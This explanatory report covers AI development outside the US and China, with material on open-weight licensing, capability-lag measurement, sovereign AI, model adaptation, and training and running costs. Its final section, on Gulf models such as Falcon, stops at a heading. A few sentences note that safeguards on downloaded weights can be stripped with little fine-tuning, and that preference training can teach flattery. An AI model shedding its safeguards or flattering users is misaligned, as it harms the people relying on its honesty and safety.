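# AI model development outside the United States and China, and whether open-weight models change the balance of power

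## What open-weight, near-frontier and sovereign AI mean

The most capable AI models come from companies in the United States and China. Since 2023, developers in the Gulf, Southeast Asia, Latin America, South Korea, India, Japan, Europe and Canada have also released large models. Some trained theirs from scratch. Many adapted a model that an American or Chinese company had put online for anyone to download, for instance to make it work better in Arabic or Portuguese. Observers conclude from this spread that downloadable models give other countries more power relative to the United States and China, and that they make dangerous capabilities available to more people. Both claims depend on a few terms that writers use loosely.

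### How developers make a large language model

A large language model is a program that produces text, and often computer code, by predicting piece by piece what comes next. It contains a neural network, which is made up of layers of simple, connected computing units. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. The largest models have about a trillion of them. The weights, which nobody writes by hand, determine how the model behaves.

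Developers set a model's weights in two stages. In the first, pretraining, the network starts with random weights and works through an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, predicting the next fragment, called a token. The training software compares each prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights to make the correct token slightly more likely. After trillions of tokens, the model has a broad command of language, facts and code. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, says this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

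A freshly pretrained model only continues text, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. Developers fine-tune it to give answers by training it further on selected examples of good responses. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that people prefer or that software can verify as correct, such as the solution to a maths problem. Fine-tuning takes much less time and computation than pretraining, but it requires a good deal of human labour.

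Developers outside the United States and China that cannot afford pretraining can start from a model that somebody else has pretrained and shared, called the base model. They can fine-tune it, pretrain it further on text in a new language, or train it on the answers of a stronger model, a technique called distillation.

Training a model from scratch takes chips, electricity, data, skilled people and money, all of which are very unevenly distributed around the world. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, and Nvidia's designs account for over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity. AI data centres have a power capacity of 29.6 gigawatts, about New York State's peak demand. The United States has 5,427 data centres of all kinds, more than ten times as many as any other country. Leading models train on tens of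 trillions of tokens, and most languages each account for only a tiny share of that text, which is one reason models do worse in them.

The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. The buildings and chips behind such systems cost far more. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), five American technology companies will probably spend over $700 billion on capital investment in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure.

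AI models need chips to answer users as well as to train. Newer "reasoning" models use more computing per answer because they write out long intermediate steps before they reply. A government that gets a model for free still needs machines to run it on.

### Degrees of openness

A finished set of weights is a file. A trillion weights stored at one byte each come to about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Whoever has the file has most of what the chips, power and money bought. Developers differ in how much of this they hand over:

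| What the developer offers | What a user can do | What a user cannot do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| An app or website | Use the model through the company's own interface | Build it into other software | Midjourney v7 |
| Access for other software (an API) | Send requests from the user's own programs to the company's servers | See the weights, or run the model without the company | Claude 4 |
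| An API with fine-tuning | Adjust the model with the user's own examples | Take the adjusted model elsewhere | GPT-5 |
| Open weights, restricted licence | Download, run and modify the model within the licence terms | Lawfully put it to uses that the licence rules out | Llama 4 |
| Open weights, unrestricted licence | Download, run, modify and redistribute it for any purpose | Rebuild it from scratch or audit its training data | DeepSeek-R1 |
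| A fully open model: weights, data and training code | All of the above, and study or repeat the training | Repeat the training without enough chips | OLMo |

The biggest difference is between the API rows and the open-weight rows. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company can monitor requests, refuse some of them and cut a customer off, and its government can order it to do so. In June 2026 a US export-control directive led Anthropic to suspend two of its models for all users, as Brookings recounts. Nobody can impose these controls on weights that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites can delete their copies, but other copies survive on private machines.

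Downloaded weights also let a hospital or ministry keep its data on site. But the developer permanently loses control of the model. Users can remove the safeguards with a little fine-tuning, and the developer cannot make anyone install a fix for a flaw. A foreign government cannot switch off a downloaded model, and for the same reason nobody can recall a dangerous one.

Licences restrict use less than the table might suggest. Some allow only research and others allow commercial use with conditions, but once the weights are released, a licence mainly restrains users who care about staying within the law. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that Meta's models were used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it.

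People often call all downloadable models "open source", which is misleading. In software, the term means that anyone can study and rebuild the whole product, but open-weight developers usually keep their training data and code private. Of the 95 notable models from 2025 in Stanford HAI's count, 80 came without their training code and only four had open-source training code. A country that builds on someone else's weights can keep the current model forever, but it has no right to the next one and cannot build it alone from what it has.

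### Frontier, near-frontier and two ways to measure the distance

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. A near-frontier, or "frontier-adjacent", model is a general-purpose model that trails the frontier but competes with models released in roughly the previous year. Either kind can be open or closed. A model loses either label over time as better models appear.

The law sometimes uses a fixed threshold instead. California's Senate Bill 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations, a measure called training compute. A fixed threshold is easy to administer, but it measures what went into a model rather than what it can do, and a model above the threshold still counts as frontier after the best models have far surpassed it.

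To say how far behind a model is, one first needs a common scale. Single benchmarks (standard tests, such as a set of maths problems) are poor scales over time, because the best models eventually get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI therefore merges 41 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its method assumes that a model's expected result on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

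expected result = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−a(C − D)</sup>)

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply results improve with capability. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should get half the marks. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together. Many models have been tested on several of the same benchmarks, and these overlaps link the benchmarks, so two models can be compared even if they were never tested on the same one. Scores are meaningful only relative to each other, and Epoch AI chose to set the score of GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, at 150.

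A scale gives two measures of how far a model is behind the best one. The score gap is the difference between their scores on a given day. The capability lag is the time between the first model to reach a score and the later model that matches it. Suppose model A is the first to reach 140, in January, and by September the best model in the world has 150. If a developer in another country releases model B with a score of 140 that September, its score gap is ten points and its capability lag is eight months.

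Published lags may follow a different rule, and the choice of rule can change the lag by months for the same models. When Epoch AI compared open-weight with closed models in May 2026, it looked for the latest date on which the world's best model was still not significantly better than the best open one. For model C that date falls in April, just before B came out, so the lag shrinks to five months. Epoch AI repeated this for each day of the period and took the average. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it refitted the index on many random resamples of the test results and counted a model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. Requiring a higher estimated score instead would have made the lag 50% longer.

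The same lag can also mean different score gaps, because the frontier advances at different speeds. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score rose by 14 points a year after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, against 6 for models without reasoning. A six-month lag is therefore a gap of seven points at the faster pace and three at the slower one. Lag differs from a model's age, since a small model released last week can be weaker than a large one from last year. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic studies evaluate AI, notes that counting months since release misses this difference between capability tiers.

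Both measures probably understate how far the followers are behind the leading laboratories. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and the leading laboratories do not always release their best models. But the measures can also underrate specialised models, since a model built for medicine or for one under-served language may get a low general score and still be very good at its job.

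### Sovereign AI and middle powers

Sovereign AI is a government-backed effort to gain more control over the computing, models or data a country relies on. Definitions differ on how much control is required. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) defines it as the extent to which a nation independently controls its AI technologies. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (Chatham House, 2026) requires only the ability to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with national interests. A government chatbot built from Meta's weights and run on Nvidia chips would hardly count as sovereign under the first definition, but it could largely qualify under the second if the government decides what it is for and could replace the chips and weights.

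Hardly anyone in this literature thinks full self-sufficiency in AI is possible. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) calls it structurally infeasible for almost any country, and Chatham House extends the point to the United States and China. Brookings, which published the paper, receives donations from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, which would lose business if governments became self-sufficient. The paper states that donations do not influence its findings. The conclusion still looks right, because no country has the whole AI supply chain at home as long as one Taiwanese company makes nearly all the leading chips.

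Sovereign AI projects differ in what they bring under a country's control. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) adopts a framework by Singh and Sengupta that separates data, compute, models and norms (rules and safety standards). A country can be strong in one of these and vulnerable in another. Japan's Noetra project, for example, is developing Japanese models for robotics with data from Japanese industry, but its planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia chips, which US export rules can cover.

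Governments also want different things from these projects. Some worry about a foreign supplier cutting off their access, or about foreign access to military data. Others want a domestic industry, models that handle the national language properly, or a say in international rules. A good Thai-language model, for example, might meet a culture ministry's needs without helping the defence ministry.

Most of these governments are what the literature calls middle powers, meaning states other than the US and China with enough wealth, technology or market size to influence how AI is built or used. Definitions vary. The analyst Anton Leicht reserves the term for the most advanced economies outside the two leaders. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that this excluded countries whose rules matter, such as Kenya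 and Brazil. It instead counts jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but are important as markets or rule-makers. France and Canada are borderline because Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but by outside estimates neither company has passed the Californian compute threshold.

Even Brookings publications disagree about how to classify Europe. Tanner and colleagues place the European Union beside the US and China as a broad leader, while the September 2026 paper treats Europe as a middle power at risk of subordination. So a finding about "middle powers" may hold for South Korea, which has chip factories, but not for Kenya.

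### Three meanings of a shift in power

The claim that open-weight models change the balance of power can mean that other countries match the leading countries' capability, that they depend on those countries less, or that they can bargain harder with them. In practice, one can happen without the others, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

Scores and lags measure how closely a country's models match the frontier. Power in this report is relative, so a country whose models improve every year gains no power if the frontier improves as fast. Open-weight models are free for everyone to download. They can bring a country that had no models closer to the leaders, but they give it no advantage over a neighbour that has the same ones.

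A country depends on foreign AI to the extent that its systems would stop working if a foreign company or government withdrew its cooperation. It can reduce that dependence without approaching the frontier. If its tax office runs a two-year-old open-weight model on its own servers, nobody abroad can turn that model off. The country will still need foreign chips when the servers wear out, and probably foreign weights when the model becomes too old to be useful.

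Bargaining power, or leverage, is the ability to win concessions by threatening to withhold something the other side needs. Chatham House recommends that countries with industrial strengths seek it by dominating one segment of the AI supply chain. Europe, Japan and South Korea already have leverage without any frontier model, because they supply lithography machines, wafers and memory chips that American AI companies cannot do without. Open weights could add to leverage indirectly, because a government with a decent free alternative can more credibly threaten to take its contracts away from an American provider. The strength of that threat depends on how good the alternative is, how large the contracts are, and whether losing them would matter to the provider.

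## 2022 to 2024: the first open models and how others build on them

At the start of 2022, only well-funded organisations, nearly all of them companies, could afford to train a large language model, and few of them published the weights. BLOOM, released that July, was an attempt to change this. It was trained by BigScience, a research collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face started with French researchers in natural language processing, on Jean Zay, a supercomputer funded by the French government. The project had over 1,200 registered participants from 38 countries (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022, *BLOOM*). The model has 176 billion parameters, or weights, and was trained on text in 46 natural and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it, under a licence that prohibited certain harmful uses.

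BLOOM was weak for its size, probably because BigScience trained it on too little text. During training, other researchers published evidence that, for a fixed amount of computing, a smaller model trained on more text performs better. BigScience added 25 billion tokens of repeated text, for a total of 366 billion.

Meta took the same finding much further with its first LLaMA models, from February 2023. They had 7 to 65 billion parameters, and the largest was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) reported in *LLaMA* that the 13-billion-parameter version beat OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on most benchmarks and could run on a single GPU, the type of chip that does most AI computing. They hoped this would "help democratize the access and study" of such models.

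Meta meant to give the weights of its first Llama model only to researchers it had approved. About a week after the release, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread online. In CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, Chris Meserole of Brookings called this the worst of both worlds, since law-abiding users still lacked access while malicious ones had it. Meta then chose to release later models openly. Llama 2, released in July 2023, allowed most commercial uses, and Llama 3.1 followed in July 2024 with a 405-billion-parameter version that came close to the best closed models of the time. By then, developers in Abu Dhabi and France had also published weights, for the Falcon and Mistral models.

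These releases let a university in Nairobi start from the same expensively trained weights as a bank in New York, and many people expected that to put developers on a more equal footing. But the weights were trained mostly on English text, so developers elsewhere still had a lot of work to do. Touvron and colleagues had filtered non-English pages out of the web crawl that made up two thirds of LLaMA's training mix. The main multilingual source was Wikipedia in 20 languages, all in Latin or Cyrillic script, which made up 4.5% of the mix.

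### What US officials expected in 2024

American officials saw open weights as a way to maintain close ties with allies, but thought they might also help rivals. *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of a 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes both effects.

NTIA expected open weights to save rivals, chiefly China, money and time. A company that downloads an American model can spend its training budget on products instead, and a government can spend the savings on talent or other technologies. Armed forces can run the model unobserved on their own machines. NTIA also worried that free weights would undercut US controls on chip exports, because a country that could download a capable model would need to buy fewer chips than if it had to train its own. Developers could also learn from a model's design. The Center for a New American Security,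 a Washington think tank, told the agency that leading Chinese laboratories had already copied Llama's architecture and training process to train models of similar quality.

NTIA expected open models to build cooperation and goodwill with allies and developing countries. It named South Korea, Taiwan, the Philippines, France and Poland as economies that actively supported open models. It reasoned that if good American models were free, other states might not build their own and would have less use for models from rival countries. It also expected widespread use of American models to help the United States set global norms for AI.

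NTIA saw the main benefit for Washington as other countries relying on American technology, which is close to the opposite of spreading power more evenly. The argument also depended on the best open models being American. The agency admitted that nobody knew how much open weights added to what rivals could do without them. It noted, for example, that hackers working for foreign states had used OpenAI's closed models even though open ones were available.

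### How to adapt an open-weight model

Suppose a team in Ethiopia wants an assistant that answers questions in Amharic. It first has to choose a base model that fits on its chips, was trained on at least some Amharic, and has a licence that allows the intended use. The largest model that scores well is rarely the right choice. A restrictive licence can stop a project after the technical work is done. *Runaway LLaMA* recounts that researchers at Stanford fine-tuned LLaMA into an assistant called Alpaca in March 2023, but held back the weights while they discussed the release with Meta. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 avoids most of these problems.

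It is harder to find out what went into a base model. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024), the technical report on a German-led model for the EU's official languages, says that open releases usually describe the architecture but often leave out the experiments behind it, and describe the training data only coarsely. Fully open models would provide these details, but according to *EuroLLM-22B* (2026) they often favour English or a few other well-resourced languages. The Ethiopian team may therefore have to choose between a model it can inspect and one that handles its language.

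The next component is the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens before the model processes it. It has a fixed vocabulary of fragments, which developers build from whatever text they have. LLaMA's tokenizer breaks characters missing from its vocabulary into bytes. An Amharic letter takes three bytes, so in the worst case the greeting *selam*, which has three letters in Amharic, becomes nine tokens, while a common English word is one. Amharic users then pay more for every answer and can fit less text into a single request.

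The team can extend the tokenizer by adding common Amharic fragments to its vocabulary. Each new fragment needs a list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and usually a second list that lets the model produce it. Developers often set these numbers to the average of the old fragments' values, then adjust them through further training. A larger vocabulary shortens text but makes the model bigger. BigScience chose about 250,000 fragments for BLOOM and aimed to stay within ten percentage points of tokenizers made for a single language. It missed that target for Arabic, with 1.34 tokens per word compared with 1.16 for the single-language tokenizer. An early version of its tokenizer also contained entire web addresses as single tokens, because some documents appeared many times in the data. A less visible failure can occur when the team has little Amharic text, because the new fragments'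 values hardly improve during training and the model may do worse than before.

The model learns most of its Amharic in continued pretraining, which requires billions of tokens of reasonably clean Amharic text and a cluster of GPUs. The main danger is forgetting. The model uses the same weights for every language and skill, so each correction that improves its Amharic can damage its English, mathematics or coding. Developers limit the damage by making smaller corrections and by mixing in text similar to the model's original training data, but without that data they have to guess the right mix.

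Forgetting also depends on which stage of training the downloaded model comes from. Training software makes large corrections to a model for most of pretraining and smaller ones towards the end, which improves the model. If another team then resumes training with large corrections, it undoes some of that improvement. OpenEuroLLM, a consortium of European universities, research institutes and companies, therefore published versions of its first model, Prelude 9B, from before and after this final phase. Others can continue training from the earlier version without a sudden increase in the size of the corrections.

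Many languages lack enough text to train a model. OpenEuroLLM (2026) found that collecting more data could not solve this for most European languages, so it worked with the EuroLLM project to generate synthetic text. Amharic has far less text online than Finnish or Czech, so an Amharic model would probably depend even more on translated or generated text, which can carry over the errors of the model that produced it.

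Fine-tuning, which then turns the model into an assistant, takes much less data. BigScience fine-tuned BLOOM on tasks in many languages using 13 billion tokens, under 4% of the number used in pretraining, and Le Scao and colleagues found that performance stopped improving after one to six billion. Finding good examples is harder than finding enough of them. Teams often translate examples from English, and the resulting assistant may answer in stilted Amharic or give advice that suits an American reader. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's earlier training to refuse dangerous requests, even when the examples are harmless.

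Memory is the other constraint. The standard training method stores about 16 bytes per parameter, because it keeps each weight, the latest correction to it and running averages of past corrections. A 9-billion-parameter model then needs around 146 gigabytes, more than one 80-gigabyte GPU holds. Another method uses less memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of additional ones, called an adapter. This often fits on one GPU, but it is generally better for teaching a model a style or task than a new language.

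In preference training, people or a stronger model compare pairs of answers, and the training software shifts the model towards the better ones. Some base models depend on others to do this: the developers' own notes in OpenLLM-France's *Model Card for Luciole-1B-Base* advise users to add such training to limit undesirable content. There are two common methods. Reinforcement learning from human feedback first trains a separate model to predict the judges' scores, then trains the assistant to score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model. For each pair it minimises

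loss = −log σ( β [ log(p<sub>w</sub> / q<sub>w</sub>) − log(p<sub>l</sub> / q<sub>l</sub>) ] )

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and q is the probability it gave before this training began. The subscript w marks the preferred answer and l the rejected one. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly the method holds the model to its starting point. The loss falls when the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, so training can fail by making both answers less likely, as long as the rejected one falls faster. A more common failure is that the model learns to be long-winded and to flatter, because judges like such answers. The team also has to find its own judges who speak good Amharic.

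A team can get much of the training data for these steps through distillation, which means training its own model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. Stanford, for instance, trained Alpaca on answers from an OpenAI model. If the teacher's weights are open, the team can also train the student to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token, which carry more information than the text alone. This is simplest when both models use the same tokenizer, so it is harder for a team that has extended its tokenizer. The student inherits the teacher's mistakes, and a teacher that is poor at Amharic is of little use for that language. Companies that sell access to closed models usually forbid customers to train competing models on the output.

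Finally the team has to find out whether any of this worked. It should test the new model against the base model in Amharic, and also in English, mathematics and coding to see what it has forgotten. Good tests in the target language are often missing. Translated ones can contain errors or ask about American law and sports, and a model may have seen the questions during training. Small tests are also noisy. If a model gets 60% of 200 questions right, the 95% margin of error is

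1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.07

or seven percentage points, so an apparent improvement of four points could easily be chance.

OpenEuroLLM has more resources for testing than most teams, yet it published in-depth evaluations of Prelude for only three languages: German, Norwegian and Finnish. In its broader multilingual tests, Prelude was among the strongest of the open models compared, but OpenEuroLLM chose the comparison models itself. GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026) points out that a user cannot tell from such an aggregate result whether the model will get the deadline on a Norwegian admissions form right.

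### What free software and published recipes save

Developers rarely write the software for these steps themselves. PyTorch, a library that began at Meta, calculates the correction for every weight automatically. Megatron, from Nvidia, spreads the work over many GPUs. BigScience combined Megatron with Microsoft's DeepSpeed to train BLOOM. Each group of GPUs held a copy of the model and processed different text, and the GPUs within a group divided the layers and parts of layers among themselves. In the best configuration, each GPU reached 156 trillion operations per second, half its theoretical maximum. Few universities could have written such efficient software on their own.

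Hugging Face hosts open models' weights and maintains Transformers, a library that loads most of these models with a few lines of code. Teams that serve many users can add vLLM, which processes requests together and stores the intermediate results compactly in memory. According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, the model runs on both Transformers and vLLM without modification. Its design closely follows Qwen 3 from the Chinese company Alibaba, but the consortium trained its own weights from scratch. Using the published design creates no lasting dependence on Alibaba, because the company cannot withdraw it.

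Published training recipes let other developers skip some experiments. LAION's *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01* trained reference models of various sizes on several open datasets, so that others can compare a new dataset with known results. Nvidia's Nemotron-CC performed best and DCLM second, and Prelude's training mix draws on both. Experiments like these take up much of a developer's computing. Touvron and colleagues estimated that developing the LLaMA models used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the four final runs used 777. A team with a proven recipe can avoid part of the other 70%.

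But a recipe does not supply data for languages that have little of it. Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025) reports that OpenEuroLLM and EuroLLM obtained 3 million GPU-hours on Leonardo, a European supercomputer in Italy, to generate synthetic text in 40 European languages. That is more than twice what Prelude's training run probably took.

Training a large model also requires people to monitor the run and deal with failures. BigScience lost one or two GPUs a week to hardware failures and kept four spare nodes (servers with eight GPUs each) ready to take over. A software bug and full disks stopped the run for five to ten hours at a time. Earlier trial runs of a smaller model on older chips had broken down beyond recovery, and the team had to change the format in which it stored numbers. Thomas van Osch, who monitors the training of OpenEuroLLM's models,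 describes his job as "model babysitter" in the project's *A series of foundation models for transparent AI in Europe*.

OpenEuroLLM published Prelude's code, settings, logs and intermediate versions, but when it announced the model in December 2026, it had not yet released the data for the final phase of training, about a fifth of the total. Nobody else can repeat the whole training run until it does.

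### What training costs

A simple formula gives the arithmetic that training requires:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, the model performs two floating-point operations (FLOP) with each parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out the corrections takes about four more per parameter. The formula leaves out some work, such as relating distant words in long texts, but it is usually close enough for planning.

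Prelude has 9.09 billion parameters, and OpenEuroLLM trained it on approximately 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 of Leonardo's GPUs. Rounding the parameters to 9 billion gives

6 × (9 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 10<sup>13</sup> = 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP

If each GPU sustains 1.25 × 10<sup>14</sup> FLOP per second, all 1,024 together do 1.28 × 10<sup>17</sup>, and the run takes about 4.2 million seconds, or seven weeks.

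That speed is an assumption, though a reasonable one. *LEONARDO* (2023), a technical description of the machine, gives its customised Nvidia chips a peak speed of 3.58 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second for this kind of arithmetic, so the assumed speed is 35% of the peak. The GPU-hours that BigScience and Meta reported imply average speeds of about 1.0 × 10<sup>14</sup> and 1.5 × 10<sup>14</sup> on similar chips. At those speeds, Prelude would have taken between six and nine weeks.

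| Training run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (2022) | 176 billion | 366 billion | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.08 million, reported |
| LLaMA, largest version (2023) | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.02 million, reported |
| Llama 3.1, largest version (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 81 million at the assumed speed |
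| Prelude 9B (2026) | 9 billion | 10 trillion | 5.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 1.2 million at the assumed speed |
| Continued pretraining of a 9B model | 9 billion | 100 billion | 5.4 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 12,000 at the assumed speed |

Training Prelude took about as much compute as training Meta's largest model of early 2023. OpenEuroLLM used that compute to train a much smaller model on far more text, and the smaller size makes Prelude cheaper to run. Its training compute was about half a percent of California's threshold for a frontier model, which is 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

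Llama 3.1 shows how much computing time a download can save. Sequoia Capital's *Meta's Joe Spisak on Llama 3.1 405B* reports that the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens using 16,000 GPUs. Repeating that run on Leonardo at the assumed speed would take all 13,824 of its GPUs for eight months. No public research machine can easily be reserved for one project for that long, because hundreds of others are waiting to use it.

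Far more organisations can afford continued pretraining. If the Ethiopian team trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 100 billion further tokens, it would need a hundredth of Prelude's compute, which takes half a day on 1,024 GPUs or eight days on 64. At an assumed rental price of two dollars per GPU-hour, it would pay $24,000, against $2.4 million for a run like Prelude's. Both figures exclude data, staff, failed attempts and experiments.

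A larger base model needs proportionally more compute to train on the same number of tokens. The European Commission's translation department obtained 50,000 node-hours on Leonardo to continue pretraining an existing model on the EU institutions' own multilingual texts, according to EuroHPC JU's *Leveraging high quality internal data of the European Institutions at scale*. Each node has four GPUs, so this comes to 200,000 GPU-hours. At the assumed speed, that is enough to train a 70-billion-parameter model on about 210 billion tokens, or a 9-billion-parameter one on nearly 1.7 trillion.

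### What it costs to run a model

A model's weights have to fit into the memory of the chips that run it. Prelude's weights take up 18.2 gigabytes at the usual two bytes per parameter, so a single data-centre GPU can hold them. Rounding each weight to four bits, or half a byte, usually causes some loss of quality but cuts the total to 4.5 gigabytes, which fits on a good laptop.

The largest open-weight models are a different matter. At four bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters, the size of the Chinese model Kimi K3, need

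2.8 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> bytes

or 1.4 terabytes. An 80-gigabyte GPU holds 0.08 terabytes, so the weights alone fill 17.5 of them, which in practice means 18. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token. This saves arithmetic, but all the weights still have to be in memory, because any of them may be needed for the next token.

Conversations also take up memory, because a model stores intermediate results for each token so that it does not have to process the whole text again. According to OpenEuroLLM's published design details, Prelude has 36 layers, and each stores 2,048 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, this is about 147 kilobytes per token. A single text of roughly 256,000 tokens, the longest Prelude can handle, needs about 39 gigabytes, twice as much as the weights. A service with hundreds of simultaneous users therefore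 needs many more GPUs than the weights alone would require.

NTIA's concern about chip controls was only partly right, because downloaded weights still need chips to run on. Servers often hold eight GPUs, so one copy of a 2.8-trillion-parameter model would occupy three servers. Running these 24 GPUs all year would take about 210,000 GPU-hours and cost $420,000 at the same assumed price. This cost would recur every year and is more than 17 times the cost of the continued pretraining in the Amharic example.

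## The Gulf since 2023

The United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Qatar have all produced large language models since 2023. Their governments pay for almost all of this work, through research institutes, universities and state-owned companies. The three countries have plenty of money and energy, but there is far less Arabic text online than English, and they need the US government's permission to buy the best American chips. Their developers have trained models from scratch, adapted American and Chinese weights, and in one case paid a Chinese company to do the adapting.

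### Falcon: from 180 billion parameters to 34 billion

Abu Dhabi's government-owned Technology Innovation Institute (TII) released Falcon 40B in May 2023. It had trained the 40-billion-parameter model from scratch on a trillion tokens, mostly from filtered web pages. TII first asked larger commercial users for royalties, but within days it switched to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

Falcon 40B went straight to the top of Hugging Face's leaderboard for open models, ahead of Meta's LLaMA 65B. This was partly because of how the leaderboard scored MMLU, a test made up of multiple-choice questions on school and professional subjects. Hugging Face's software compared the probabilities a model gave to each full answer, while the test's creators had compared only the probabilities of the answer letters. When Hugging Face tried both methods that June, Falcon led LLaMA by 53% to 49% with Hugging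 Face's method, but LLaMA led by 64% to 56% with the creators' method.

Falcon 180B had a better claim to first place. TII trained it on 3.5 trillion tokens, using up to 4,096 GPUs in Amazon's cloud, and released it in September 2023. Its leaderboard average was 68.74, against 67.35 for Llama 2 70B, the strongest American open-weight model that month. But users had to fit 2.6 times as many weights into memory for a lead of 1.4 points. By December, Alibaba's Qwen-72B had overtaken it with less than half the parameters.

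TII then turned to smaller models. It released Falcon 2, with 11 billion parameters, in 2024. The *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (2024) describes the model's licence as based on Apache 2.0, with an added acceptable use policy. Falcon H1 followed in May 2025 in sizes from 0.5 to 34 billion parameters. TII trained the largest version on about 18 trillion tokens, five times as many as Falcon 180B. The newer model is a fifth of the size, so training it took about the same amount of compute, but it is much cheaper to run.

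When TII released Falcon H1 in May 2025, the leading open-weight models were two Chinese ones, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, which are roughly twenty and seven times as large. TII mostly compared Falcon H1 with models of up to about 70 billion parameters.

### Why a hybrid model handles long texts more cheaply

Falcon H1 combines two ways of using earlier text. Most language models are transformers, which rely on a mechanism called attention. For each token t, attention calculates a weighted average over all the tokens so far:

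output<sub>t</sub> = Σ<sub>s ≤ t</sub> w<sub>t,s</sub> v<sub>s</sub>

Here v<sub>s</sub> is a list of numbers that represents token s, and w<sub>t,s</sub> measures how relevant that token is to token t. The model computes a separate w for every pair, so a text of n tokens requires about n²/2 of them. It also has to store intermediate results for every earlier token.

The other mechanism, Mamba, keeps a running summary called the state. In simplified form it works like this:

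h<sub>t</sub> = a<sub>t</sub> h<sub>t−1</sub> + b<sub>t</sub> x<sub>t</sub>

output<sub>t</sub> = c<sub>t</sub> h<sub>t</sub>

The new token x<sub>t</sub> changes the state h. a<sub>t</sub> controls how much of the old state the model keeps, b<sub>t</sub> controls how much of the new token it adds, and c<sub>t</sub> controls what it reads out. All three depend on the current token, so a person's name can change the state a lot, while a filler word can leave it almost unchanged. The state is the same size after ten tokens as after 100,000.

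A text of 256,000 tokens is 32 times as long as one of 8,000. Attention compares pairs of tokens, so it needs about 1,000 times as many calculations for the longer text, while Mamba needs 32 times as many updates.

Mamba's fixed-size state cannot hold everything. If a contract mentions an account number on page 3, the number may have faded from the state by page 200, while attention can still look it up. Developers therefore combine the two. In Falcon H1, every layer has a Mamba branch and an attention branch side by side, according to *Component-Aware Self-Speculative Decoding in Hybrid Language Models* (2026). That study uses the separation to generate text faster. The model drafts the next few tokens with its attention branch switched off, and the complete model then checks them. Alibaba's small Qwen3.5 model is a different kind of hybrid. According to *Component Ablation for Efficient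 Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026), 18 of its 24 layers use a form of attention that needs less computation, and the other six use full attention.

Because Falcon H1 still has attention in every layer, the computation it needs grows faster than the length of the text. It saves computation and memory by making the attention part smaller. Prelude, the European model discussed above, needs about 39 gigabytes to store its intermediate results for 256,000 tokens. If its attention stored a quarter as many numbers per token, it would need about 10 gigabytes, plus a small fixed amount for the Mamba state.

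TII released Falcon H1 Arabic in January 2026, in sizes from 3 to 34 billion parameters. It accepts up to 256,000 tokens, enough for a full legal contract or medical record. Middle East AI News' *Falcon H1 tops new global sovereign AI index* reports TII's claim that the largest version beat Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B on a public leaderboard for Arabic. Both date from late 2024, and neither specialises in Arabic. The result therefore supports the case for specialising in a language, but does not show that Falcon H1 Arabic is near the frontier.

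TII has since specialised further, launching Falcon-Emirati and other Arabic models in October 2026. According to Al-Ittihad's *الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026), Falcon-Emirati has 7 billion parameters and is meant to understand the Emirati dialect, including its idioms and cultural context.

### Jais, K2 and the return to training from scratch

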